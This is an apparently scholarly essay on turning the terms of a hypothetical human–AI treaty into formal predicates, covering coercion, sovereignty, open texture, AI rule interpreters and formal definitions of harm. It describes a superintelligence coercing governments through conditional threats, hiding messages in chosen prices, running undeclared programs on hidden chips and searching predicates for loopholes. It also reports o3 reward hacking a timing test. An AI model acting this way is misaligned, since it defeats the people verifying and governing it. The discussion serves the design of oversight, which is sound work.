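The number of bits an AI sends is a poor measure of its influence. It can make a threat with one bit by answering "no" to the question "Will you keep the power stations running if we pass this law?" A year's weather data for a continent takes many billions of bits and contains no threat. Even a limit low enough to rule out almost all useful advice would still let the AI make threats.

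### Conditions on the content

The parties could also restrict what the messages say. Computer scientists call the deliberate release of part of a secret "declassification", and they can state the condition exactly: if the officials act the same way in two runs and the released facts are the same, the two runs must look the same to the officials. If the only released fact is the AI's monthly steel price, the officials may learn only that price.

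However, the AI chooses the price and can use it to encode a message. A price between 500.00 and 599.99 dollars has 10,000 possible values, so it can carry about 13 bits. The parties could agree on a formula that sets the price from public data, leaving the AI no choice. That works for prices and notices but not for advice, because nobody has a formula for good advice.

For advice, the drafters would need conditions such as "true", "relevant" and "not threatening". The message "If the northern dam fails, 40,000 homes will lose power" is a forecast if it comes from an engineer, but it may be a threat if the sender controls the dam. A rule that looks only at the words can't tell the two apart. An AI could also mislead officials by choosing which true statements to send, which is a problem of manipulation and belongs with clause 8.

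### Can coercion be formalized?

The International Court of Justice's test has two parts. The first is fairly easy to turn into a list, because the parties can name the decisions that must stay free, such as elections, appointments, budgets and constitutional amendments. The second is coercion. A natural attempt at a definition is that the AI coerces a government if it makes the government worse off for choosing one of its options, but "worse off" needs a baseline for comparison.

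Suppose a country's yearly output is 100 units without the AI and 150 with its trade. The AI announces that it will stop trading if parliament taxes data centres. The country would lose nothing compared with a world without trade, which makes the announcement an offer, but it would lose 50 units compared with the present, which makes it a threat. After ten years of cheap imports, the country's own factories may have closed, and its output without the AI may be only 30. The formula gives a different answer for the same announcement depending on the baseline.

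The court's treatment of the sugar quota and the embargo fits the first baseline, though the court did not explain its finding in those terms. This makes the legal rule a poor model for clause 5. Nicaragua could look for other buyers and sellers, but a government that depended on a superintelligence for medicine and electricity would have no other supplier, and the AI could coerce it without force by stopping deliveries.

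A more promising approach reverses the security condition. A conditional threat works by making the AI's conduct depend on what the government does, so the parties can require the AI to set the same prices and make the same deliveries in any two runs that differ only in parliament's votes on the listed matters. This condition needs no baseline, and the AI can prove it from the design of its trading program by self-composition. A kernel like seL4 could help enforce it by running that program in a partition that receives orders for goods but no news of votes. The court applied a related idea to humanitarian aid, saying it must go to anyone in need in Nicaragua, not only to the contras and those close to them.

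This rule also has gaps. Some votes should affect trade, such as a vote to buy more steel, so the parties need a list of permitted effects. An AI could raise prices whenever opinion polls favoured the tax and still satisfy the rule, because the polls are the same in both runs. To prevent this, the drafters would have to treat polls like votes. The AI could also bluff, threatening to stop deliveries without making them depend on the vote. But the government would have no reason to believe the threat if it trusted the proof that deliveries did not depend on the vote.

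### Clause 5 in part

Four pieces of clause 5 can therefore take a formal shape.

- Territory: no vehicle controlled by the AI enters the airspace or waters on an agreed map without a permit in the humans' log.
- Channel: the AI's messages reach officials only through the registry.
- Volume: the registry's log contains at most ten million bits from the AI in any day.
- Conditions: the AI's prices and deliveries do not depend on votes on the listed matters, apart from the listed effects.

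The rules on territory and volume are conditions on a single log. The other two rules are hyperproperties, so the AI has to prove them from its design. Ten million bits is roughly a million characters of plain text, which is plenty for advice or propaganda.

An AI that kept all four rules could still pay for a candidate's campaign or buy every newspaper in the country. The drafters could add a ban on payments to politicians and a cap on media ownership, the kinds of terms the previous sections turned into predicates. But each would cover only one method of influence, and the AI could look for another.

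### Promises to respect sovereignty

States face a similar problem with each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as independent countries, which they call "trampling". The AI in their analysis is a tool of one state and not a party to the agreement, but the stronger side still has to reassure a weaker one about what it will do once it has far more power.

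Patell and Guest propose, among other things, writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how an AI system should behave. They point to texts that the United States has already accepted, such as the United Nations Charter. They treat the proposal mainly as a signal, since training does not reliably make a system follow its specification. The proposal also does not produce a formal predicate. One could prove that the specification contains a certain sentence, but the AI would still have to interpret "sovereignty" in each case.

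A stronger version would guarantee that American AI systems could not or would not help with trampling. Rivals would have to verify that every capable system they know about lacks the ability or disposition to help, and that no other capable systems exist. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify, and think the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. Clause 5 would require verifying the same two things, because the AI might prove that its declared trading program ignores votes while an undeclared program on hidden chips sets terms for the government. Clause 1's register of chips would be the main defence against that.

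A guarantee about one system also would not automatically cover the next. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult and warn that the same technique could make badly chosen principles permanent. It might also stop people from correcting a system with the wrong goals.

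## Open-textured terms and their precise substitutes

A term is open-textured if its meaning doesn't settle how it applies to cases nobody foresaw. "Sovereignty" is an example, as are "harm" in clause 7 of the specimen agreement and "autonomy" in clause 8. An AI that promised to respect sovereignty would have to decide what the word covers each time a new case came up. Open texture is the usual reason for thinking that no one can write such terms as formal predicates. The usual reply is that the parties can agree on a precise substitute, a formal predicate that replaces the term. Substitutes work better for some terms than for others, and they work worst against a party that is good at finding loopholes.

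### Cats, gold and vehicles

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He asked what we should say about a creature that looked and behaved like a cat but later grew to a gigantic size, or about a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. People would have to decide whether to call these things "cat" and "gold", because nobody had such cases in mind when they learned the words.

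Waismann was arguing against verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in how we would verify it. According to Margalit's summary in *Open Texture*, he argued that no set of rules can settle how an empirical term applies in every possible situation, since nobody can imagine them all, so nobody can conclusively verify a sentence that contains the term. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) traces this incomplete verification to incomplete definitions, and those to incomplete descriptions of the world. A description of a hand can include its size, its colour and the chemistry of its bones, and there will always be more to add, whereas the lengths of a triangle's three sides describe the triangle completely. A formal predicate needs data that are complete in this way.

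The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought the idea into law. In a 1958 article he imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. According to Brian Bix, Hart thought people apply such a rule by starting from the situation it was aimed at, here a motor car, and asking whether the new thing is enough like it in the respects that matter. Those respects depend on the rule's purpose. An electric toy car is harmless if the purpose is to protect the grass but a nuisance if the purpose is quiet. Hart thought that the people who made the rule had not yet chosen between peace in the park and the children's pleasure, and that someone would have to choose when the toy car arrived.

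Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with a case from the core. Some veterans want to mount a working World War II military truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as arguing that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. If Fuller was right, even a formal predicate that matched the word "vehicle" perfectly could fail to match the rule.

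### Ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts

Ambiguity and vagueness are easier to repair than open texture. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, as "to sanction" can mean to approve or to punish, and a drafter can fix it by choosing one. A vague word, such as "soon" or "large", has borderline cases, usually along a scale that everyone understands. A drafter fixes it with a number, as clause 6 does with its 72 hours. Waismann held that more accurate rules can cure vagueness but not open texture, which he described as something like the possibility of vagueness. A word that has no borderline cases now may gain one when something new turns up.

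*The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example. Shortly after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, a woman in Texas who was 34 weeks pregnant was ticketed for driving in a lane that requires at least two people in the car. She contested the ticket on the ground that her unborn child was now a person and therefore counted. The rule gave an exact number, but for years nobody had needed to ask who counted as a person.

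In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie identified a harder kind of term, the essentially contested concept, such as democracy or social justice. People can dispute whether a policy is just even if they agree on every fact and have considered every unusual case, because the dispute is about what they value. The parties cannot find the correct definition by drafting more carefully, so they can only bargain over one.

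In the agreement, clause 1's "computation" is open-textured but hardly contested, while clause 8's "autonomy" is open-textured and contested. Guitton and colleagues use "open-texture" to cover ambiguity, vagueness and contested concepts, so their figures measure all three together.

### The argument against formal predicates

The argument that open-textured terms can't be formal predicates runs roughly as follows.

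1. A formal predicate gives a verdict on every possible input, by a rule fixed in advance.
2. An open-textured term has possible cases on which its meaning gives no verdict.
3. A rule that gives a verdict on those cases therefore adds something that the term's meaning does not contain.
4. So no formal predicate has the same meaning as an open-textured term.
5. When a treaty uses the term, the parties have agreed to what the term means.
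6. So no formal predicate can say what the parties agreed.

One way to resist is to let the predicate leave some inputs undecided. It could return "banned" for registered cars, "permitted" for prams and wheelchairs, and "undecided" for everything else, and logicians have well-developed systems with three truth values. An AI could then prove that an act was permitted, and a judge could settle the undecided cases. The parties would have less to stipulate, but the lines around the decided cases would still be exact, and a strange enough object could fall inside them, such as a pram with a petrol engine, which would be permitted because it is still a pram.

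A second doubt concerns the claim that a word's meaning can leave a case undecided. Some philosophers, notably Timothy Williamson, think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On that view, an exact predicate for "vehicle" exists, though no one could ever write it down. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes the related complaint that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate what words mean from what we can know. Drafters need a rule they can write down, so they do not have to settle this dispute.

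The claim is also false of records, as opposed to things in the world. If a park keeper's form describes each object with 40 yes-or-no answers, there are about 1.1 trillion possible completed forms, and a rule can assign a verdict to each in advance. But two objects with the same 40 answers can deserve different treatment, and someone has to decide how to answer the questions for each object. The open texture has moved from the predicate to the step that turns the world into data, which a proof does not cover.

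The most serious problem with the argument is that if open texture alone ruled out a formal version of clause 7, it would rule out one of clause 1 as well. Nearly every word for things in the world is open-textured, including "computation" in clause 1, as the example of chips with analogue circuits showed. Open texture matters more in clause 7 because people care a great deal about what counts as harm to them, whereas nobody minds much how the parties classify an analogue multiplication, provided that they settle it. Open texture becomes an obstacle when unforeseen cases are frequent, when much depends on them, or when the parties disagree about how to decide them.

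Formal logic can also handle obligations. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) encodes logics of "must" and "may" in a standard formal language that existing theorem provers can handle. One of its case studies formalizes two rules from European data protection law, which require companies to process personal data lawfully and to erase data they have processed unlawfully. Simple logics of duty produce contradictions when someone breaks the first rule and so triggers the second, but the logic used in the case study does not. However, the formalization treats "lawfully" as an atom, so someone else has to say which acts are lawful.

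A more modern objection is that people could skip the definition and train a neural network on a million human verdicts about vehicles. Once its parameters are frozen, the network is a formal predicate, since it always gives the same answer to the same input. An AI could prove that the network had returned "not a vehicle" for a given record. This does give a verdict on every input without a written rule. But the parties would be stipulating a very large number of answers that they haven't looked at, and for cases unlike anything in the training data, those answers may not be what people would decide.

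### How far people agree

All this would matter little in practice if people nearly always agreed on how to apply open-textured terms. Much of the best-known evidence is instead about whether people agree on which terms are open-textured.

Guitton and colleagues' main result comes from 20 law students in ten pairs. Each student read about 5,300 words from four European texts, including the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights, and listed the open-textured words. When the students worked alone, the average Cohen's kappa was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Each student then saw the words that only their partner had listed and could adopt them, and the average rose to 0.70. The higher figure partly reflects how readily people accept a colleague's suggestion. Guitton and colleagues argue that the students did not accept words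 at random, because they gave much the same mix of reasons in both rounds.

Two students who both mark "reasonable time" agree that the phrase is open, but one may think that 90 days is reasonable and the other may disagree. The study did not ask them to apply the words to cases.

The study gives an idea of how common open-textured terms are. It found them in 60 per cent of clauses using a word list from a small first round, and in 66 per cent using the list from the 20 students. The researchers chose laws that they expected to contain many such terms, so a treaty written with formal predicates in mind could have fewer. The students' list includes "respect" and "without interference", so clauses 5 and 8 would count as open-textured. It also includes "month", because months differ in length.

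In a follow-up study, *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton 2025), 12 annotators assessed the terms that two language models had marked as open-textured in the GDPR. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 0.84 and llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.67 on F1, a measure that combines the share of marked terms that were right with the share of right terms that were marked. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. The more lasting result is that the annotators again agreed little with one another, so the standard used to score the models is itself unreliable.

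Other researchers have tested how people apply rules, some with Hart's own example. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, found that both the text and the purpose of a rule affected whether people thought someone had broken it, and that the text counted for more. People gave more weight to the rule's moral purpose when they judged spontaneously, and kept closer to the text when they had reason to think analytically. Kevin Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, compared people's own judgements about what counts as a vehicle with those of people who had only a dictionary definition or data on how writers use the word. People using either tool did not reliably reach the same judgements as people using neither. An agreement that defined "harm" by a named dictionary would therefore be using a substitute for the word's ordinary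 meaning, and possibly a poor one.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies with 5,794 participants, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. Most people relied on a rule's letter more than its spirit, and legal experts did so more than laypeople. In a game where two players gained by giving the same answer but could not communicate, they moved towards the literal meaning. Two people who disagree about morality can still both read a rule's wording, and the parties to an agreement between humans and an AI would be in a similar position. Replacing an open-textured term with a precise one extends this reliance on literal meaning as far as it can go.

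### AI models as judges

AI models disagree about open-textured rules too. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) opens with a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. Told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus and that a couple insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When it was later told that time had passed, it applied the same rule and let them out, reasoning that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

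In one experiment, five open-weight models judged whether chatbot replies followed 56 rules taken from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. On 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the cases. They disagreed in more than 85 per cent of cases on two of these rules, one requiring a reply to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment and the other requiring it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The parties in the earlier example who froze a network as their definition of "vehicle" would face this problem when they chose the network, because different networks would give them different treaties.

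He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell every model how to interpret the rules, using 12 strategies adapted from the methods of American judges, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the text or following its broad purpose. On the five rules that had divided the models most, nearly every strategy led to less disagreement than giving no instruction. Without instruction, the models tended to read rules broadly.

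The other remedy was to reword the rules. He and colleagues had a single model judge each case 12 times, once under each strategy, and measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the verdicts match and 1 when they split evenly. The rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" had an entropy of 0.413, about what it would be if one of the 12 verdicts differed in every case. After an AI system reworded the rule as a duty to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the entropy fell to 0.033. Most of the seven people who checked the chosen rewordings saw no substantial change in meaning.

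Another rewording changed "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation" and several other things to "must not infringe upon" them, and the entropy fell from 0.345 to 0.096. A reply that takes no notice of anyone's privacy does not infringe on it, but some people would say it doesn't respect it either. The judges may agree more because the new rule requires less. Clause 8 of the specimen agreement also depends on the word "respect", and a drafter could make it more consistent in the same way, though the new clause might also require less. He et al. acknowledge that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that the new rule matches what the rulemaker intended.

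Some lawyers and judges have proposed that language models help courts interpret contracts and statutes, or even do it in their place. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply that the models "are not yet fit for use in judicial chambers".

### A formula for driving carefully

If both parties prefer a rule they can check, they can define a term for the purposes of the agreement, as contracts routinely do. The earlier clauses did this by replacing "facility" with a built area above 1,000 square metres and "reduce the sunlight" with two minimums in watts. The argument against formal predicates does not apply to terms defined this way, because it assumed that the parties had agreed to the ordinary meaning.

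The best-known attempt to replace a standard of conduct with precise rules comes from Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The law expects drivers to take reasonable care, which is too vague to program. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a few precise rules instead, one of which sets the gap a car must keep from the car in front.

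The rule assumes a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at c metres per second squared. The driver or computer behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which the rear car may speed up by as much as a, and then brakes at b or harder. If the rear car is travelling at v and the front car at w, the least safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2c,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the distance in which the front car stops.

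Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is one second, the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². Only b remains to be chosen. If b is 4, the gap is 30 + 1.5 + 136.1 − 56.3, or about 111 metres. If b is 6, the third term falls to 90.8 and the gap is 66 metres. The table shows two more consequences of this choice, assuming cars five metres long.

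| Assumed braking of the rear car, b (m/s²) | Required gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour | Speed at impact if the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 111 | 930 | no impact |
| 5 | 84 | 1,210 | 53 km/h |
| 6 | 66 | 1,520 | 69 km/h |

The formula is exact and a verifier can check a log against it, but it doesn't determine which row is "careful". That depends on how much traffic a society will give up to protect people driving with poor brakes or on wet roads. The two-second rule that driving instructors teach gives 60 metres at this speed, which amounts to assuming that b is about 6.4. Society now makes the value judgement by choosing b. This is progress, because people who disagree can argue about 4 against 6 knowing the consequences of each, and once they settle on a number, nobody has to judge individual drivers.

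A safe following distance for cars is easier to formalize because it depends on few quantities and everyone knows roughly what a good answer looks like. A formula that required only a two-metre gap on a motorway would obviously be wrong. For a contested concept, the parties would first have to agree on which quantities belong in the formula.

### What the substitute costs

A rule might replace "vehicle" with "anything that has an engine and weighs more than 50 kilograms". It would then ban ambulances and Fuller's memorial truck but allow horse-drawn carts and 15-kilogram electric scooters. Lawyers call such rules over-inclusive and under-inclusive. They contrast rules with standards, such as "drive carefully", whose content a judge works out case by case.

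Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) argues that comparisons of rules and standards are often unfair because they set a simple rule against a complex standard. A rule can have as many exceptions as its drafters care to write. For Kaplow, the difference is that drafters give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards. Writing a detailed rule takes a lot of work, but only once, so it is worthwhile when the same situation recurs many times. A formula for following distance is worth writing because cars follow one another on motorways all day. Under an agreement with a superintelligence, by contrast, the acts that people most need to worry about may each happen only once, and they will be of kinds that nobody has described yet.

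Economists have reached a similar conclusion by studying contracts. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), by Oliver Hart (not the legal philosopher) and John Moore, studies a buyer and a seller who cannot write down in advance what should happen in every state of the world. They leave gaps and renegotiate once they know which state has occurred. Because each side knows that the other will take part of the gain in that later bargain, each invests too little beforehand. Between humans and an AI, the bigger worry is who will be stronger when the gap comes to light. In Mohseni's model, people keep only as much as their leverage can secure, so if a gap appears in year ten, the leverage each side has then will decide how it is settled.

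*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward a designer gives a robot to an incomplete contract. Suppose the reward is for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase stands in the way. A human worker whose contract never mentions vases will walk around it, because workers read contracts against a background of shared norms and know that a court would too. The robot lacks that background and knocks the vase over. A precise substitute for an open-textured term leaves out the background on purpose, because a verdict that depended on shared norms would no longer follow from a fixed rule.

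Gaps between a term and its precise substitute matter more when someone is searching for them. A rule that gives the wrong answer in one situation in a million is excellent if situations arise by chance. But a party that can examine ten million possible actions before choosing will find about ten that the rule wrongly allows, and it can pick the one that suits it best. Tests on ordinary cases are therefore weak evidence of how a substitute will hold up. Guitton and colleagues note that whether someone contests a settled term depends partly on having the time and money. A superintelligence would have plenty of both and could contest every term at once.

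Today's AI models already do a small version of this. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's o3 model had to make a program run faster, and it interfered with the way the test measured time. The result satisfied the test, but the program was no faster. When METR asked o3 whether this kind of behaviour followed the user's intentions, o3 answered no in all ten trials. So the model seems to have understood the purpose of the task, but its score did not depend on that understanding.

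The parties can limit the damage by making the substitute stricter than the ordinary term, so that every act that satisfies the predicate also satisfies the term on any reasonable reading. The AI's proof that an act satisfies the predicate then also proves that it satisfies the term, and the only drawback is that the predicate forbids some harmless acts. Choosing 111 metres over 66 is a step toward this, as is listing the permitted DNA sequences. This would be worthwhile wherever people can do without the harmless acts. But the strict version of a broad term can forbid nearly everything. An AI that had to be sure of never harming anyone, on any reading of "harm", could hardly act at all.

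### Agents that read the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, by Maas and Olasunkanmi, instead proposes keeping the treaty in ordinary legal language and building AI agents that apply it. Such an agent follows the instructions of the state that deploys it but refuses any that would breach a designated treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi see this as a remedy for several weaknesses of agreements about AI, including the intrusive monitoring that such agreements might otherwise need and the risk that AI agents will exploit loopholes, whether or not a state has told them to.

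Open-textured terms are attractive because they let the reader consider a treaty's purpose. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the usual rule is to interpret a treaty in good faith, according to the ordinary meaning of its terms in their context and in the light of its object and purpose. An agent that followed this rule would see that replacing visible sunlight with infrared defeats the point of clause 2, even though every satellite reading stays above the floor. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider whether agents could apply the Convention's rules, and whether states could write special rules of interpretation into a treaty and set up bodies to settle disputes. They present the framework as conditional on further technical and legal work.

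The experiments by He and colleagues give one reason for caution. Five models given the same text often reached different verdicts, although instructions on how to read it narrowed the differences. The parties could write such instructions into the treaty, much as *Treaty-Following AI* suggests. A harder problem is that this proposal concerns agreements between states, whose agents have no stake of their own. In the specimen agreement the AI is a party, so it would be interpreting its own promises. It might do so in good faith, but the humans would need to verify this, and good faith depends on the AI's dispositions, which logs don't record.

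The parties could instead appoint a frozen model to read the treaty, much as the family and the travel agency appointed an expert to rate hotels. The AI would prove only that this model had returned "complies". But the AI could look for acts that the model misjudges. A superintelligence would probably find such acts easily if the humans chose a weak model that they had studied closely. A stronger model would be harder to fool, but people might need the AI's help to build it.

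## The promise to do no harm

In Clause 7 of the specimen agreement, the AI promises to harm no human. The word "harm" has no sharp boundaries, but several researchers have written exact definitions, first for planning software and later for medicine and self-driving cars. Each definition becomes a formal predicate once the parties fill in some blanks. The definitions differ on simple cases, mostly because of the blanks.

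### Leaving things as they were

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) starts from Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The agent in the paper is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one example, it has to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable files to do so.

They proposed two constraints. Let W₀ be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, W₁ to Wₙ the states after each of its n actions, and C a condition such as "file f still exists or has a copy on tape".

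- dont-disturb(C): if C holds in W₀, it holds in every Wⱼ from W₁ to Wₙ.
- restore(C): if C holds in W₀, it holds in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

An agent under a dont-disturb constraint may never break the condition, even for a moment and even if a human orders it to. Under a restore constraint, it may break the condition as long as it restores it by the end of the plan, and a direct order takes priority. Neither constraint requires the agent to repair anything that was already broken. Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every constraint. If deleting a file would violate a constraint, the planner can copy the file to tape first or look for another plan.

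For clause 7, C could be "person p is alive and uninjured". This is a safety property, so a log can show a breach. But Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent knows the initial state completely and is the only cause of change. In the real world, about 60 million people die each year, roughly two a second, so the formula would be false within seconds of signing, whatever the AI did. Weld and Etzioni offer their constraints only as an illustration and end by asking how to relax these assumptions. They also doubt that the inaction half of Asimov's rule is easy to formalize, because an agent with that duty might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers.

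### Harm compared with a default action

On the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an act harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This distinguishes the deaths an AI causes from other deaths. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula. The formula requires a causal model, which is a set of equations that determine each outcome from the action and some background factors. To calculate what would have happened instead, one changes the action and keeps the background factors the same.

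Let a be the action, y the outcome, U(y) a number for how well off the person is, and ā a default action chosen for comparison. In the simplest case, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)},

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each term asks how much better off the person would have been, counts zero if the answer is "no better", and weights the result by its probability given what actually happened.

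Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Either way, 80 of every 100 patients survive. With "no treatment" as the default, treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 harms ten of every 100 patients, because half of the 20 it kills would have recovered untreated.

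A clinical trial can't reveal this difference, because no patient is both treated and untreated. The survival rates alone show only that each treatment harms between zero and 20 patients in 100. The parties could use the upper figure and do without a causal model, but they would then judge treatment 1 to be as harmful as treatment 2.

Drafters also cannot avoid the problem by scoring outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that for almost any score that depends only on the context, the action and the outcome, the environment can change so that an agent with the highest possible score does needless harm. A clause that only capped the death rate would have this weakness.

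### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, reply that many of the puzzling cases are familiar puzzles about causation, which causal models can handle. In their definition, an action x that leads to outcome o harms a person if two conditions hold:

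- u(o) < d, where u measures the person's welfare and d is a default level of it.
- For some alternative action x′ and some better outcome o′, doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

They count x as a cause of o if, for at least one choice of other facts to hold as they actually were, replacing x with x′ in the model results in o′. The harm is "strict" if, in addition, x′ with no facts held fixed would not have left the person worse off than o.

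They apply this definition to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It will hit the car in eight seconds, but its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more seriously. If the model contains only the options "do nothing" and "hit the fence", the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he would have escaped unhurt if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that it is about which options the model should include.

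### The same cases under each definition

The table applies all three definitions to the two treatments, a theft, and a gift that never happens. For the patients, the default action is "no treatment", the default level of welfare is survival, and the doctor can choose either treatment or neither. The first column relaxes Weld and Etzioni's assumption that only the agent changes the world, so that the disease can also kill.

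| Case | Don't disturb | Default action | Default level of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives 100 patients treatment 1 | 20 breaches | harms 0 | harms 16 |
| Doctor gives 100 patients treatment 2 | 20 breaches | harms 10 | harms 16 |
| Doctor gives 100 patients nothing | 50 breaches | harms 0 | harms 46 |
| Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have | breach | no harm, or harm if Eve's conduct stays fixed | harm |
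| Alice keeps her own clubs instead of giving them to Bob | no breach | no harm | no harm |

The 16s in the last column appear because that definition compares the doctor's choice with every alternative. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 1, 16 would have survived treatment 2, and the same holds with the treatments swapped. If the doctor can only choose between one treatment and nothing, the figures return to zero and ten. Richens and colleagues object that people normally call treatment 1 less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful to them. They concede that the stricter comparison may suit a doctor who knows in advance how each patient will respond. A superintelligence would be much better than any human at predicting those responses.

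Eve would have taken Bob's clubs if Alice had not, so Alice's theft does not count as harm under the simple default-action formula. The same problem could arise if an AI seized a power grid a day before a rival could. Richens and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if Alice had not robbed Bob and Eve had still behaved as she actually did, which makes the theft harmful. But someone has to decide when to hold Eve's conduct fixed. They describe a sharpshooter who kills a captive painlessly to spare him death by torture. The equations are the same as for a thief who steals one dollar and so prevents a better thief from stealing two, yet most people would say that the thief harmed his victim and the sharpshooter did not.

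The definition with a default level of welfare handles the stolen clubs without any such choice, but holding facts fixed can also assign blame where none seems due. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots the soldier dead. Had the officer tried, a second marksman would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second marksman did not fire, the rescue succeeds, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

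Failing to help is the hardest case for a superintelligence. Beckers and colleagues set the default by what people are entitled to expect. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in parts of Europe. Richens and colleagues point out a difficulty with defaults, using a case in which Eve would not have dared to rob Bob if he had been holding a golf club. For Eve to have harmed Bob, the default has to be higher than his welfare after the robbery, but then Alice, who could have given him a club, harmed him too. If the default is survival, an AI that could prevent most deaths would break clause 7 many thousands of times a day by doing nothing.

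### The model, the measure and the sum

Both later definitions require a causal model, which for clause 7 would have to cover everything the AI might do to anyone. Critics of provably safe DNA synthesis thought one virus in one body was too hard to model. Beckers and colleagues do not expect a single correct model to exist even for small cases.

They also require a measure of welfare that puts a broken arm, a lost job and a bereavement on one scale. It is not always obvious whose measure to use. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, the parent's view of the child's welfare may be the right one.

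A ban on all harm needs no method for adding up harm to different people, because harm is never negative, so the total is zero only if each person's harm is zero. But every useful act carries some risk. If an AI's plan exposed each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-billion chance of death, the expected number of deaths would be eight. A workable clause therefore needs a limit above zero. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) shows that the obvious method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. That method treats exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, which doctors do routinely, as equal to killing one chosen person, which nobody would permit.

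Limiting harm to a low level instead of zero need not sacrifice much benefit. Richens and colleagues used a model, based on data from randomised trials, of how patients respond to different doses of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. Compared with the dose that reduced symptoms most, a lower dose cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

### The baseline problem

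Whether an action counts as harm often depends on the baseline. In an invented example, a region had 8,000 deaths a year when the agreement was signed. The AI then took over the region's hospitals, and deaths fell to 3,000. Now the AI withdraws half of its service, and deaths rise to 6,000. The table counts only the net change in deaths.

| Baseline | Deaths a year | Extra deaths from the cut |
|---|---|---|
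| The world at signing | 8,000 | 0 |
| A world in which the AI never acted | 7,000 | 0 |
| The AI does nothing from today | 15,000 | 0 |
| The AI carries on as last year | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The AI does the best it can | 1,000 | 5,000 |

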